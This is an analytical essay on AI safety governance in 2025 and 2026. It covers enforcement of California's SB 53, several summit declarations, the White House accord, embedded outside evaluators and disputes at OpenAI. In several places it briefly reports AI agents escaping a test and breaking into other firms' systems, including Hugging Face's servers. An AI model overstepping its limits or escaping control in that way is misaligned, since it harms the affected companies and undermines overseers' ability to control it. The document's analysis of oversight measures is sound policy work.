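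The clearest change is in the documents companies publish. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Anthropic also kept its older policy, so like OpenAI it can loosen the promises that go beyond the law with less legal risk. It is hard to tell whether the companies intended this, because lawyers might recommend a separate document for clarity alone.

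OpenAI's first dispute under SB 53 concerned ambiguous wording. In February 2026 The Midas Project claimed that the company had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. The two sides disagreed over whether the framework required safeguards for every such model or only for those that could also work alone for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

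That September the group made a second complaint, described in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models. Before 2026 such complaints could only embarrass a company. Watchdogs can now accuse a company of breaking the law, but the public still depends on them to notice violations.

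The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), writing that SB 53 provided no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Large developers do have to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. But according to Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a company may set another reasonable schedule.

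In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's basic design. Companies know most about the technology, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives officials ways to check them. They see SB 53 mainly as a way of gathering evidence for later laws. That is a reasonable aim, but the law yielded little evidence from the Hugging Face incident, the most serious of its first year.

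OpenAI's reaction to the incident partly contradicts the prediction that companies will try to escape a hook. It had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also paused some internal work on Astra until its controls were stronger (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The attack seems a likelier cause of the pause than the law, which didn't require one. Supporting stricter rules also put OpenAI at little disadvantage at that point, because they would bind its competitors as well. The state later accused OpenAI of withholding information required under the existing rules.

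The best evidence that outside oversight has delayed a model comes instead from OpenAI. When it restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured agreements meant to keep its safety committee independent of the business. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally requested the delay of a model and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger control by OpenAI's non-profit parent, welcomed this but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee made the requests. The committee existed before the agreements, so it might have delayed the models without them.

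## Governments' declarations on AI safety in 2025 and 2026

While California and the European Union were attaching penalties to companies' promises, most national leaders were signing statements with no legal force. Six such statements appeared between February 2025 and December 2026. King Charles III hosted the meeting that produced the last one.

### Paris and New Delhi

The summit after Seoul took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit, though Britain had called the first in the series, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. The Paris statement was largely about narrowing digital divides and speeding up progress towards the United Nations' development goals, with a focus on open AI models (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

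The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories, apparently including bodies such as the European Union and the African Union Commission.

The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration, apparently for different reasons. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had warned the summit against excessive regulation. A British spokesperson said the declaration had too little practical content on global governance. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, called the summit a setback for managing AI risk.

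India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States endorsed the declaration, along with China and dozens of other countries. The declaration was worded generally and created no duties. The many signatures from Paris and New Delhi therefore don't show much agreement about frontier models, because neither text was mainly about them.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

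The next text was narrower. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly and after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions those incidents and makes three requests:

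- companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including testing before deployment and independent evaluation;
- governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents; and
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The third request went further than the Seoul commitments, which gave no outside body a role in judging thresholds, but the signatories asked governments only to explore the idea.

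Counts of the signatories vary. The Finnish presidency's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. That matches the published list, which includes two Finns and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), from a day later, gives 21 countries plus the Commission. The list was open to further endorsements, so another country may have joined by then.

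France was not on the list, although Germany and Spain were. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that the United States, China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea were also missing, and cautioned that not signing is different from opposing the idea. France's later conduct supports that caution, since seven weeks afterwards President Emmanuel Macron hosted a declaration that mentioned the Call as part of its groundwork.

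### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The accord has two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the first name reflects Trump's order the same day that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

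The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
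4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the law requires those outside audits, and an auditor who approves false accounts can be sued or lose its licence. The accord has no equivalent. It also has no risk thresholds, so an auditor could find every control working while the company releases a model that an earlier version of its own framework would have barred.

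The accord created no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball. The third layer depends on outsiders examining such complex models, which he said was very hard. He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that could deal with misuse. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers and so would be an obvious agency to act if a signatory broke a public promise.

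Supporters and critics agree that the accord is self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a positive step in many ways but said it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

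In December the White House's AI task force added deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and the internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. The people who check the controls are due a month before the controls are. That may only reflect the time it takes to build the controls, and some companies already have them. The deadlines are checkable, like the Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks, but nobody has announced a penalty for missing them.

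### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video link. The French presidency calls the resulting text the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, while the Government of the Netherlands published it in full as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike the Call and the accord, this text was signed by both several governments and several companies.

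The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, covering misuse, growing autonomy and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments promised whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns without retaliation, and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage.

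Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no shared risk limits. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions between Europeans and Americans, then held confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles do not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system".

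Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly". Few people would object to any of them. The practical implications under each heading are more specific. One example is letting people have a person review the most important AI-assisted decisions about their health, education, security or legal cases.

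It is not clear that any company signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026), a second-hand account, cites a report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke only of "voluntary support". The Ditchley Foundation's description is the safest to use, because it names companies whose people contributed but does not call them signatories.

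Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could no longer act as though they alone decided what happened.

### Testing, shutdown and incident reports

The 2026 texts overlap most on three subjects, and the qualifying words differ a good deal.

| Text | Outside testing | Shutdown | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
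| Call for Control, September | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | No specific request; AI must remain under human control | "Shared reporting of serious safety incidents" |
| White House accord, September | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Not among the four layers | Reports go to a committee of the company's own board |
| Paris declaration, November | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" | Developers commit to mechanisms to shut down operations "within their control" | Signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements |
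| Dumfries House Principles, December | Not in the ten headings | Not in the ten headings | Not in the ten headings |

The Call has the firmest wording on testing, but no company signed it, and "mandatory" could mean required by law or by a company's own protocol. Governments can read it either way, depending on whether they want legislation.

In the Paris declaration, developers promise to support outside evaluation, but only in ways that are appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practices. The last condition removes most of what the promise could have added, because a company that already admits outside evaluators can continue as before, and one that has never admitted any can cite that as its existing practice.

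A few lines earlier, though, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, together with independent third-party evaluation. A company can therefore quote the looser sentence to anyone who tries to hold it to the stricter one, just as readers of the Declaration of Helsinki could choose between paragraph 29 and its note. The stricter sentence also depends on such a standard existing. The European Union's code of practice may count as one, but Britain has no general AI law.

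The Paris declaration's firmest wording is on shutdown. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut models down, including during training and internal use, here without the qualifier "as appropriate". The phrase "within their control" still excludes copies that other people have downloaded, which is a large exception for companies such as Mistral that publish the weights of many of their models. Developers also did not promise to use the mechanisms in any particular circumstances. In Seoul, companies had promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they chose themselves.

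Measured against the events that prompted them, the texts are weakest on incident reporting. Suppose a company's agents escape from a test and enter another firm's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July. Under the White House accord, the teams running the controls would report to the board committee, so the directors should learn of it. Under the Call, governments should be sharing such reports, but no company has promised to send them any. The companies that signed the Paris declaration, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, are "committed to information sharing" in general, but on serious cyber incidents they only recognise the value of timely reports and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

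The sentence on incidents does not set a deadline, name a recipient or define a serious incident. The European code does all three, so companies that signed both have a much clearer duty under the code, which is the older text.

### Who signed what

| Text | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China, France and India, but not the United States or Britain | None |
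| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China | None |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 (list at launch) | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission | None |
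| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | None | No official list of signatories; people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed |

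The row for the Paris declaration follows the Dutch government's list. Stanciuc's press report of 10 November lists six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, including the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The lists may differ because some parties confirmed or withdrew around the time of the meeting. Anyone relying on the press report would think that Britain had again stayed out of a Paris text.

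Only five countries signed both the Call and the Paris declaration. Germany, Spain and 13 others signed the Call but not the declaration, but they may not have been at the meeting, so this is weak evidence of disagreement. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies that signed both the White House accord and the Paris declaration. Google and Meta, which also build some of the most capable models, signed the accord but not the declaration. No Chinese company signed any of the 2026 texts, and the Chinese government signed none after New Delhi.

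### Assessors inside the companies

The clearest change in practice that autumn was in outside evaluation. On 15 October, 16 days after the White House accord, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

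In mid-November 2026, OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR is only partly comparable to bank examiners, because it has access to AI companies only by agreement. Examiners work for a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't ask them to leave. If METR finds something alarming, it can tell the public, subject to redactions. Redactions limited what outsiders could learn from its November review of Anthropic's research.

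Even so, this goes well beyond what the Paris declaration required of either company. The declaration probably didn't cause it, since Anthropic's announcement came first and both companies must have been negotiating these arrangements for some time. The declaration's phrase about existing practices may describe what the companies were already doing. A better test of the new texts is whether companies that have not announced arrangements like these, such as Google, Meta and xAI, meet the accord's December deadline for working with outside evaluators.

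### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors depend on staff who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

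The researchers dispute OpenAI's version and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that the company's internal statements about the dismissals might discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

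Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing the messages and the policy. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes briefing an evaluator could still share something that company rules did not let the evaluator see, particularly if the rules were vague. The company could also enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose disclosures were unwelcome.

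Whatever the truth, other employees now know that a conversation with an evaluator can come up in a dismissal. A month later, OpenAI signed the Paris declaration, in which developers recognise the importance of reporting lines "that protect internal researchers". Within about a week it had also named METR as one of its embedded assessors. A written rule on what staff may tell assessors, shared with the assessors, would help both sides. The confidential channels that governments have promised whistleblowers could also help, but governments have not yet delivered them.

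### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September, three days before the Call, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

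The claim looks hard to prove from public statements alone, because executives can express the same opinion without having agreed on anything. But the claim can have an effect even if no court accepts it, as American banks showed when they left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

A waiver would remove most of the legal risk, but competitors allowed to discuss how fast to release products might use that permission to protect prices or shut out smaller rivals. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported that most of the antitrust experts it had asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to write and easier to withdraw. It would not protect a company from private plaintiffs such as these subscribers, though a judge might give it some weight.

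The White House accord may be easier to defend under antitrust law than a pact to slow down. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, as competitors in many industries do, and nothing in its four layers limits how many models a company releases or when. The president's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law, but it makes a claim of secret collusion harder to sustain. A joint promise to delay dangerous models would be more open to challenge, because delay reduces what customers can buy. Antitrust law therefore gives companies a reason to agree on audits and committees but not on when to stop. That could be one reason the 2026 texts contain so much about evaluation and so little about pausing, although companies also have plenty of commercial reasons to avoid promising to pause.

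### Whether the texts compete or add up

The texts are compatible on paper. A company could satisfy all of them by letting outsiders test its models before release and audit its controls, installing a way to shut its models down, and reporting every serious incident. The Paris signatories presented their declaration as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control, but did not name the White House accord. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris declaration, and so took on more than they would have under either alone, because only the declaration covers publishing evaluation results and shutting down models, and only the accord covers board oversight.

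If a European minister asks one of the others, such as Google or Meta, why it did not sign in Paris, the company can answer that it has already committed itself at the White House to independent audits. The accord is a rival standard that the American government accepts, as the FDA's good clinical practice was. It is also easier to meet in at least one respect, because reports from its four layers go to the company's own directors and it includes no promise to publish anything. The American government can also cite the accord as a reason not to legislate or join an international agreement. Duball describes it as a stopgap in place of the federal legislation that Trump opposes.

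The accord could still be the most effective of these texts. It covers four of the largest American developers, it sets dates, and the government that sponsored it has the power to regulate the signatories. Several of the companies that signed in Paris have models well behind the frontier, so the declaration's broader list of promises covers fewer of the models that worry people most.

The Call's signatories wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could convene states when a model crossed a threshold. The Paris signatories still listed verification as an urgent subject but mentioned no such institution. Britain may revive the idea. It takes over the presidency of the G20, and ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the Manchester summit in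 November 2027. According to Thesis9, he has also warned that waiting until then would be too slow.
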